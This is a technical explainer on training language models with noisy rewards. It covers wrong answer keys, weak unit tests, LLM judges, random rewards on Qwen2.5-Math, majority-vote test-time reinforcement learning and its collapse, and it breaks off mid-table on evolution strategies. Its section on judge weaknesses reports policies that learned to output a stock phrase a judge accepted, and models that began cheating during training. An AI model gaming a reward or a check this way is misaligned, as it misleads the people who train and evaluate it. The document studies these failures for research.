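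These mistakes were a particularly harsh choice because Yang and colleagues took them from the model's latest answers, so the wrong keys changed as the model changed. With an ordinary answer key, which stays fixed, the model may eventually stop giving the wrong answers that the key contains.

In contrast, Zhu and Kang found that random labels did much more harm than the model's own mistakes. When they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, their model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This may be because a model can sometimes guess such a number. If one answer in a group of 16 matches the key, its advantage is +3.87, while the other fifteen get −0.26 each, so a lucky guess has a large effect on the model. Neither study tested this explanation.

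#### Correcting the key

Zhu and Kang also studied errors that human annotators had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction, which they did by hand. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and, separately, on the corrected ones. All five scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher with the corrected examples. Three of the models were not from the Qwen family, which makes this the broadest evidence that wrong answer keys do harm.

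Changes to the training algorithm achieved much less. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO on mathematics data in which 50% of the answer keys were wrong, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. One was the forward correction, which probably failed because knowing the true overall error rate isn't enough to identify which questions have a wrong key.

Yang and colleagues replaced suspicious keys automatically during training. Even on questions with wrong keys, the model's most common answer is often right early in training, because reasoning it learns from other questions carries over. After several passes through the data, their method replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent and was also the most common one in earlier passes. (A later section covers training in which such votes are the only key.)

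With half of the keys wrong, the method raised the average score from 35.5% to 41.9% when the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes, and from 36.1% to 44.9% when they were text it rarely produced. In the first case, more than 90% of the model's most common answers on the selected questions were right. With 90% of keys replaced by the model's mistakes, the method reached only 25.1%, about the same as no training. The method needs enough correct keys to start improving the model before it can rely on the model's own answers.

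### Unit tests and language models as verifiers

The errors in the controlled experiments were easier to exploit than some real ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines mistakes in the unit tests that come with MBPP, the set of Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, 15.3% of an untrained model's programs passed these tests but failed a more thorough set, although only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The false positives did not grow over 800 steps, probably because a program that wrongly passes one problem's tests rarely contains anything that would help with another problem, so the model had no general trick to learn.

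A language model that judges every answer is more likely to have a weakness that the model being trained can exploit on any problem, but a good enough judge can still be a useful verifier. Plesner and colleagues had judges read each program and predict which unit tests it would pass, instead of running the tests. Qwen3 8B started with a validation reward of 0.487 and peaked at 0.900 when trained with the real tests. It reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, or 93% of that gain, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, or about half. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the judges differed in both the number and the kinds of mistakes they made, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

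*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of many judges on 2,000 human-marked answers, half of them correct. Qwen3-1.7B agreed with the human verdict 81% of the time, Qwen3-4B 92% and the best judge 96%. Gupta and Joshi report that in the study's training runs, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than at the start, while those with 92% or more improved it.

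That threshold is surprisingly high. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an 81% accurate judge has a J of 0.62. If the errors were random, a policy would learn well from such a judge, since Lv and colleagues' model learned with a J of only 0.2. The judges' errors must therefore have been more harmful than random ones, or more common on the policy's answers than on the benchmark, and both are plausible. On a second set of 1,000 answers, chosen because strong judges disagreed about them, Qwen3-1.7B was 51.5% accurate, while rejecting every answer would have scored 70.9%.

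The threshold does not apply to every verifier. Math-verify, the program Zhu and Kang used to compute rewards in mathematics, scored only 67% on Yan and colleagues' first set. In mathematics, rule-based checkers like this one err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and a policy can often avoid these rejections by writing its answers in the expected form.

#### When a policy finds a judge's weakness

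Gupta and Joshi describe several cases in which a policy learned to produce outputs that a judge wrongly accepted. In one, 94% of the outputs became the same stock phrase, with no solution to the problem. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy settled within about 170 steps on outputs without any solution. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether a policy found the weakness was partly luck, and a single run without problems does not show that a judge is safe.

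Nearly all of this evidence involves Qwen models, and other families may behave differently. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. In one experiment, researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and lost their ability to solve the task honestly. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that collapsed with 30% random flips, cheated little or not at all. A model that copes well with random errors may therefore be more vulnerable to exploitable ones, perhaps because it more easily finds new ways to earn reward.

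#### Better judges

Replacing the verifier with a more accurate one often improves the trained policy less than the gain in accuracy would suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite a specialised judge that was far more accurate than math-verify but improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than math-verify did. A method that takes less compute is to keep the rule-based checker and have a small language model recheck only the answers it rejects. In a sample of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Rechecking raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. It cannot remove the checker's false positives, and the small model may add some of its own.

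If the problem is an exploitable judge, developers can search for outputs that fool it and train it to reject them. In one study, this prevented all eight collapses previously seen across two datasets, and on one dataset it cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. A fresh search still found inputs that the improved judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. The policies did not find these inputs during training, but a stronger policy or a longer run might.

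## Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training in mathematics. A simulated coin flip decided the reward for each answer, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

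Researchers still disagree about the cause. A full explanation has to cover what moves the model in a consistent direction when the rewards are random, and why moving in that direction produces more right answers in this model but not in most others.

### The experiment and the puzzle

Shao and colleagues used GRPO with 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. The table shows its gain after 300 steps.

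| Which answers earn a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match a label believed to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

(Some of the labels in the second row were in fact correct, as Zhu and Kang later found.)

The model still eventually gained 15 to 20 points when the chance of a random reward was changed from 50% to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% per answer. At 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no reward and so produce no update, which leaves roughly one group per step that does. When no answer earned a reward, the model did not change.

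Most other models did not benefit from random rewards. The Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, with 1.5 billion parameters, took more than 100 steps to improve and gained only 4.9 points on AMC, a set of competition problems.

GRPO penalises answers with below-average rewards. When rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too, so rewarding mostly right answers doesn't explain the gains. The average advantage is zero for every answer. Youden's J is 0, so the theory predicts only aimless drift. Drift could raise one run's scores by luck, but Shao and colleagues saw gains with several random seeds.

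### A habit worth amplifying

Before training, 65% of the model's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the program and then predicted the output. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for the others. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain.

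The same habit ruined the models in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments because those models made up the outputs, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B often predicts them correctly, even to many decimal places.

To test whether code causes the improvement, Shao and colleagues made models begin every answer with a sentence saying they would solve the problem in Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. One version of OLMo already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but strengthening that habit would not help, because it was right only 21% of the time when it used code, compared with 40% when it didn't.

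Writing code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain disappeared, as expected. But when they added the same condition to the rewards for matching wrong labels, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before. Rewarding answers that avoided long repetitions also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models and hardly any others, so these models had more than one useful behavior that rewards could strengthen.

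The starting score was also low for this model. Without training, other ordinary prompts raised it to between 55.8% and 63.2%, and a paragraph of Latin placeholder text raised it to 68.8%, 2 points below the 70.8% the model reached with random rewards. The placeholder's success was partly luck, since other meaningless prompts did not always help.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one. They compared the reported scores with official or standardised evaluations of the same models, and argued that a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model when the untrained model is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

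### How clipping could favour likely answers

A push toward familiar behaviour would help this model because of a habit it already has. Shao and colleagues suggest that the push comes from clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can change the model.

The training algorithm updates the model several times on each batch and applies the limit to every token (a word or part of a word). In this experiment, a token's probability could rise or fall by 20% before the algorithm stopped pushing it further in that direction.

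With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average while a token stays within these limits. Once the token has risen past the upper limit, only downward pushes still count, and once it has fallen past the lower limit, only upward ones do. Clipping therefore pulls probabilities back toward their old values, but it treats common and rare tokens differently:

- A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never pulls this token down. It can only push it back up after a fall below 0.68.
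- A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so even a tiny rise is enough for clipping to pull it back down.

On this account, common tokens gain at the expense of rare ones, and the model does more of what it already did most.

Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the model's tokens rose during training with clipping and stayed about the same without it. When they disabled clipping in three different ways, random rewards gave no reliable gain. Two of the ways changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch. This cut the number of updates to an eighth, so these runs had less opportunity to improve regardless of clipping. The third removed clipping from the formula, and the results varied widely between seeds, with some runs reaching high scores. They called the mechanism a conjecture in 2025 but present it as the explanation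 in a revision from February 2026.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

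This calculation is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares only typical sizes. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update is noise that averages to zero, while the correction may have a consistent direction. As with the walker that has a 51% signal, a steady push one seventeenth as large as the noise overtakes it after about 17² ≈ 290 updates. The original run had 300 steps with several updates in each, which is enough for this to happen. But the steady part of the correction could be much smaller than one seventeenth of the noise, so the ratio doesn't show whether clipping explains the improvement. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against that explanation.

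Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but in their experiments scores could rise whether variety grew or shrank. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations.

### Problems the model had seen before

MATH-500 may have been in Qwen's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. This would be hard to do without having seen the problems. If Qwen had also seen the solutions, further training might make it better at recalling them without improving its mathematics.

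*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which made this case, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculation problems that it could not have memorised. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but training was unstable with random or incorrect ones. With inverted rewards, where J is −1, performance quickly collapsed. These results are much as the theory predicts.

Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's release, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But the test has only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points.

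Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They tracked *perplexity*, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a text. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, but the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They also found a few middle layers of Qwen that seem to trigger the recall. They could increase or reduce the gains on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers.

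Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a problem the model had really learned to solve would also meet that test. They also compared the results with LiveMathBench, a benchmark they consider free of leaks. The model improved slightly there too, on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Recall cannot explain that improvement, which may come from better formatting or from abilities the model already had.

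The model also seems to have memorised more than individual answers. According to Shao and colleagues, it stays accurate on a familiar problem with different numbers, but stops writing code when the problem is rewritten as a different story. It may have learned a method that it applies only to problems with familiar wording.

Contamination also doesn't explain why training with random rewards changes the model's behaviour. Even if the model has memorised half of the test, something in that training must make it recall the answers more often. Clipping and contamination could therefore both be part of the explanation.

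### Model strength and hidden ability

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit from random rewards because these models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. In a group of G answers with n right ones, correct rewards give the right answers a total of n(G − n)/G above the group's average. This total is 4 for 8 right answers out of 16, and 1.75 for 14 out of 16. With random rewards, all of it is lost on average, and the variance of the loss is a quarter of the total. A model that gets 14 answers right therefore loses less on average, and its scores should fluctuate less.

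This explains stability better than improvement. The average push toward right answers is zero however strong the model is, and the formula gives the same result for 2 right answers as for 14. Chen and colleagues also prove a result that does depend on the model's strength. For strong models, more of the damage comes from rejecting right answers than from rewarding wrong ones. That doesn't show why scores should rise either.

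Their experiments offer more direct support. Random rewards improved both a distilled Llama model, which had been trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its score fluctuated without improving much. They conclude that contamination cannot fully explain the gains. But they also write that both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this model is not a clean control.

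Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of answer quality from the effect of the model being trained. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens of carefully selected text. They collected answers from each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards. The table shows accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems, with 16 runs per row.

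| Source of answers | Version trained | Before | Average gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the difference must come from the model being trained. Both versions also gained more on average from the later version's answers, which fits Chen and colleagues' account.

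The best scores can be misleading. In the second row, one run reached 80%, but the average final score was only 18%. Finding the 80% model requires checking answers, which supplies the information that the rewards lacked. Random drift could produce a few large gains, but many small losses should balance them. The positive averages therefore suggest that something besides drift raised the scores, although they come from 16 runs whose results varied widely.

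In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, so the model could not have been recalling answers to them during training. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but when the entire prompt was random, no run scored above 23%. They conclude that the prompt brings out abilities the model already has but rarely uses, and that random updates sometimes strengthen those abilities.

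This account also fits the rest of OLMo's development. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards helped but random ones still did little. Some runs with random rewards improved greatly, but only after the switch to selected text. Shao and colleagues found no such gain in the finished OLMo model, but they tested it on harder problems, and a typical run may gain little even when the best one gains a lot. The account is less specific about why the useful updates outweigh the harmful ones, so the source of the average gain remains uncertain.

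### Which models learn from weak supervision

If training mainly draws out existing abilities, a model's earlier training should also determine how well it learns from other kinds of poor supervision. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with very few training problems, with wrong labels, and with rewards derived from the model's own outputs. They recorded when each run *saturated*, or when its training reward first came within 1% of its maximum. The table shows results for training on only eight mathematics problems.

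| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 gain by then | Further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

In the Qwen models, reward and test scores rose together for a long time. The Llama model soon earned nearly the maximum reward on its eight problems but gained much less on new ones. The length of the rise is only a rough guide to how much a model improves. The plain Qwen model saturated earlier than the mathematical one but gained slightly more on MATH-500, though less on the AMC problems and on a set of hard science questions.

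The Llama model's training reward rose in almost the same way whatever share of the labels was wrong, which suggests that it memorised wrong labels as readily as right ones. Its test performance suffered when at least half of the labels were wrong. A model can memorise a wrong label if the label stays the same, but it can't memorise a reward set by a new coin flip each time.

Whether a model improves from weak rewards appears to depend largely on its pretraining. Qwen models also saturated early on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on more mathematical text and then on worked examples with explicit reasoning. The model then improved under all three kinds of weak supervision, where it had previously failed. The worked examples were necessary, and the extra text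 strengthened their effect. Examples that showed only the final solutions did not work.

They also found that models which saturated late tended to give reasoning that supported their answers, while those that saturated early often reached correct answers through steps that did not justify them. The variety of a model's answers did not predict success.

A large gain on MATH-500 does not always show that a model has learned mathematics. In this study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.0 points after training on eight graph puzzles, nearly the same as its gain from random rewards.

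### Checking whether the reward taught anything

The random-reward run suggests that the information in the correct rewards accounted for about 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain. With 500 questions, that figure is uncertain by about 2 points, and more if the training runs vary. A developer who saw only the 29.1-point gain might conclude that the correct rewards had taught the model a great deal.

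The most direct control is therefore a second run with random rewards and the same model, problems, prompt and algorithm. Such runs can drift a long way, so the comparison should use the average of several seeds. Lv and colleagues and Rad and colleagues already included this control in their experiments with flipped rewards, in the runs with a J of 0. Those runs produced little or no gain, so the gains at higher values of J must have depended on the remaining signal.

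A training run that rewards only the required format shows how much of the gain comes from presentation. Testing the untrained model with several good prompts takes even less compute. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8% with placeholder text in its prompt. With that score as the baseline, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to less than 10.

Shao and colleagues also recommend testing several model families. They tried two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that rewards agreement among the model's own answers. Both improved Qwen models but often did not improve others. Testing on a newer Qwen model is not enough, because Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B.

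Finally, the test should have enough problems, and they should be newer than the model. If two trained models disagree on 20% of questions, detecting a 7.7-point difference with 80% power takes about 260 questions, or nearly nine years of AIME. A program can produce that many problems more easily, but they usually test a narrower skill.

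## Majority votes used as the answer key

Unlike a random reward, a model's own answers carry some information about which answers are right. When a model attempts the same problem many times, its most common answer is often the right one. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a training method called test-time reinforcement learning. The method needs no answer key, so a developer can train a model on the same questions it has to answer.

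For each question, the model writes 64 answers. A program uses the most common final result as the label, even if it gets far fewer than half the votes. Answers that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 answers. The updated model answers the questions again, and the program derives new labels from its new answers.

The table shows average scores before and after this training. GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

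| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The largest gain on AIME 2024 was 27.3 points, or about eight more of its 30 questions answered correctly. Some of that gain probably has little to do with voting. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the same model's score on these problems by 10.2 points, and Gupta and Joshi warn that the model may have seen the problems before. The Llama result is harder to explain this way, since random rewards barely helped Llama models.

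### Wrong labels, right rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the majority label was right for only 37% of questions. Yet 92% of the rewards matched those a correct answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call the first figure *label accuracy* and the second *reward accuracy*.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 7, and the model's ten answers are 12, 12, 7, 3, 5, 9, 20, 31, 44 and 60. The label is the most common answer, 12, which is wrong. As a result, the two 12s are rewarded by mistake and the 7 gets 0. The other seven answers also get 0, as they would with the correct label, so 70% of the rewards are still right.

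If a label is right, every reward based on it is right. A wrong label produces wrong rewards only for answers that match it and answers that are actually right. If 63% of labels are wrong but only 8% of rewards are, these two groups must make up on average about 0.08/0.63, or 13%, of the answers to a question with a wrong label. The model's wrong answers were indeed very scattered, and its most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of all its answers.

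A reward accuracy of 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The model was right about 13% of the time, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have had a reward accuracy of 87%, and the model would have learned nothing from it. Zuo and colleagues point out that weaker models can get more accurate rewards. This is largely because weaker models give more wrong answers, which a verifier can score correctly just by rejecting them.

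The votes still carried a strong signal. When a wrong answer wins the vote, it has at least as many votes as the right answer, so right answers marked wrong made up at most half of the incorrect rewards, or 4% of all rewards. If 13% of the sampled answers were right, at least two thirds of them were marked right, compared with fewer than one in ten of the wrong answers. Youden's J over all the questions together was therefore at least 0.64.

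That average includes questions with right labels and questions with wrong ones. When the label is wrong, GRPO trains the model toward the wrong answer. In the example, each 12 gets an advantage of +2 and the 7 gets −0.5. Training can still work, probably because the methods rewarded on correctly labeled questions also help on others, while a preference for 12 on one question and 35 on another doesn't generalize.

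The results support this. A model that only learned to repeat its first majority answers could not score higher than that first vote, but on AMC the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above it. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its scores on others, and on MATH-500 its progress was close to that of a model trained with the real answers.

Part of what carried over may have been more concise writing. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, well below the 3,072-token limit, and its accuracy on those problems rose by 45 points. On the hardest level, accuracy rose by only 17 points, although it started from nearly the same level of accuracy.

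### How a wrong majority confirms itself

Rewarding the commonest answer makes it more common, so it is more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle for answers that are popular but wrong. The ten-answer example might develop like this:

| Stage | Votes for 12 | Votes for 7 | Other answers | Average reward | Reward accuracy |
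|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Later | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 30% |
| End | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |

The label is wrong from the start, but it does limited harm at first because few answers match it. As more answers match it, the reward rises and becomes less accurate. Once all ten answers match, they earn the same reward, and training on this question stops.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training to completion against one label, with a KL penalty of strength β, multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The next round starts from those higher odds, so the answer's share approaches 100% if it keeps winning and each update makes some progress. They checked this on four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 answers per vote. The winning answers rose from between 7% and 15% of the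 votes to more than 98% after 50 steps.

In a larger experiment, a KL penalty with a β of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. At that β, the formula multiplies the odds by e^200, so the penalty was probably far too weak to keep the answers varied.

Taking more votes made training less stable. With 32 answers per question, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer got through the whole training set. More votes identify the model's most common answer more reliably, which reduces noise but doesn't correct the systematic error when that answer is wrong.

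This theory doesn't fully explain a collapse, though. If every question kept its first majority answer, the model would end up with the score of its first majority vote, which is usually higher than its average score. Reward accuracy would fall to the level of label accuracy, because unanimous answers are either all right or all wrong, but test scores would improve. For scores to fall, the model must start getting some questions wrong that it used to get right. This can happen because training on one question also changes the answers to others, and the vote rewards any habit that makes answers agree, such as answering 1 to every question, which would earn the maximum reward.

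### Collapse on larger training sets

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority votes worked as well as the real answers, or better, on three sets of competition problems. Later, reward accuracy and test scores fell while the reward kept rising. Even after extensive tuning, training with the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

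Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these majority-vote runs, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, again while the reward rose. A fall like this can partly reflect answers becoming unanimous, so the declining test scores are clearer evidence of harm. In another study they cite, the share of correct answers during training dropped from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

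Rewarding the model's confidence directly was no safer. He et al. tried four such rewards. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and the model learned to write very short answers. Two rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat itself. Performance deteriorated more slowly with majority voting and with the fourth reward, which measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform guessing.

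How soon training failed depended strongly on the starting model. With majority votes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200, and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. A Qwen model of the same size that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers stayed above 0.8 throughout. A reward accuracy near zero means the model is almost unanimous and wrong on nearly every question. If training had only preserved the initial majority answers, accuracy could have fallen that low only if nearly all of those answers were wrong.

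He and colleagues suggest choosing a model for ordinary reinforcement learning by its time to collapse. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training with real answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs. The test requires correct labels because it defines collapse as a reward accuracy below 1%, though they say it requires none.

#### Why small sets are safer

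Small training sets avoided the collapse. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and failed with 512 or more. They repeated the three smallest settings with three seeds. They suggest that a model can memorise a few problems without changing much in general, and found that it moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. A simpler reason may also contribute, since training effectively stops once the model's sampled answers agree on each of the 32 problems.

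AIME 2024 has 30 questions, well within the safe range. MATH-500 is about as large as the smallest set on which training failed, which had 512 problems. But Zuo and colleagues went through MATH-500 only 10 times, while the failed run went through its set about 37 times, so stopping early may have mattered as much as the size of the set.

The small sets were safe even with bad labels. He et al. picked 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, and the model trained on them still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. The labels can hardly have taught it the right answers, so the improvement looks much like the gains from random rewards.

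### Losses hidden by the average

A developer without an answer key cannot measure reward accuracy, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no formal framework exists for deciding when majority-vote labels are reliable. Even a test with known answers can mislead a developer who looks only at the average.

Suppose a model answers five questions correctly 60% of the time and another five 20% of the time, for an average of 40%. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, and that answer is wrong on the second five, the model will score 100% on the first five and 0% on the rest. Its average rises to 50%, but it can no longer solve five questions that it used to solve sometimes, and it hasn't learned to solve any new ones.

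Gupta and Joshi cite measurements from three models that show this pattern. Together, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Giving the model several attempts at each problem reveals such losses, because a correct answer that used to appear one time in five no longer appears at all. Later training cannot reward an answer that never appears.

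### A little outside checking

Several methods try to make better use of the votes alone. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards all the information in the losing answers. In the example, 7 and 60 get the same reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search. Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilising methods of this general kind can delay a collapse, but cannot correct a systematically wrong majority without an outside signal.

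A small amount of outside information helps much more. One surveyed method requires the majority answer to pass a formal proof check in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. It checks only one answer per question, however many the model has sampled. For three models, the average score on nine benchmarks was about the same as with real answers, for instance 35.40 compared with 35.56.

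The proof check can pass wrong answers, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and the translation of the question into that statement can be wrong. Of the answers that pass, 84.5% are right. That accuracy is apparently enough to stop popular wrong answers from taking over, at least in mathematics, where formal proofs are possible.

Buying correct labels is an option in more fields. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose at random. A label changes nothing if the majority was already right, so random selection wastes many labels. In one set of measurements, the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500. Labeling a random fifth of the questions would correct a fifth of those errors, while using the same number of labels only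 on questions the majority got wrong would correct 77%.

On AIME 2024, where 73% of majorities were wrong in the same measurements, even perfect choices would correct only 27%. Real choices would correct fewer, because nobody knows in advance which majorities are wrong. Weak agreement is a useful clue at first, but it disappears as the answers concentrate, so labels are probably more useful early in training.

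Even a poor checker can help if it only adjusts the vote. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, only 25 to 39% of the answers the checking tool approved were right. Giving the approved answers extra weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

Suppose the wrong answer 12 gets three votes, the right answer 7 gets two, and five other answers get one each. The tool approves both 7s, one of the 12s and three of the others, so a third of its approvals are right. If approved votes count triple, 7 beats 12 by 6 to 5. The tool's mistakes matter little because they are spread over several answers. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made training worse, perhaps because on some questions the tool approved only wrong answers.

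A model can sometimes check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression and then judged whether it was valid. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5 while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-trained version of the model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model improved with only one.

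## Evolution strategies: scoring random changes to the weights

An *evolution strategy* scores whole models, unlike reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers. The training program makes copies of the current model, adds small random numbers to all the weights in each copy, tests the copies, and moves the current model toward the changes that went with higher scores. One copy's score gives almost no information about any single weight, but researchers have trained models with billions of weights this way, using about 30 copies per step.

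### From scores to an update

Each step has four parts:

1. The program draws N random perturbations, ε₁ to ε_N. Each contains one random number per weight, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It multiplies each perturbation by a small number σ, adds it to the current weights, and scores the resulting copy.
3. It standardises the scores in the way GRPO turns rewards into advantages, which gives each copy a value Z.
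4. It moves the current weights by the score-weighted average of the perturbations:

new weights = old weights + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

where α is the step size. The program never calculates a gradient, which saves a lot of memory.

Suppose a model has only two weights and a true score of 50. Increasing weight 1 by one unit raises the true score by a point, decreasing it by one unit lowers it by a point, and changing weight 2 has no effect. Each measured score is off by about 4 points.

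| Change to weight 1 | Change to weight 2 | True score | Measured score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 51 | 48 | −0.49 |
| +1 | −1 | 51 | 56 | +1.48 |
| −1 | +1 | 49 | 51 | +0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 49 | 45 | −1.23 |

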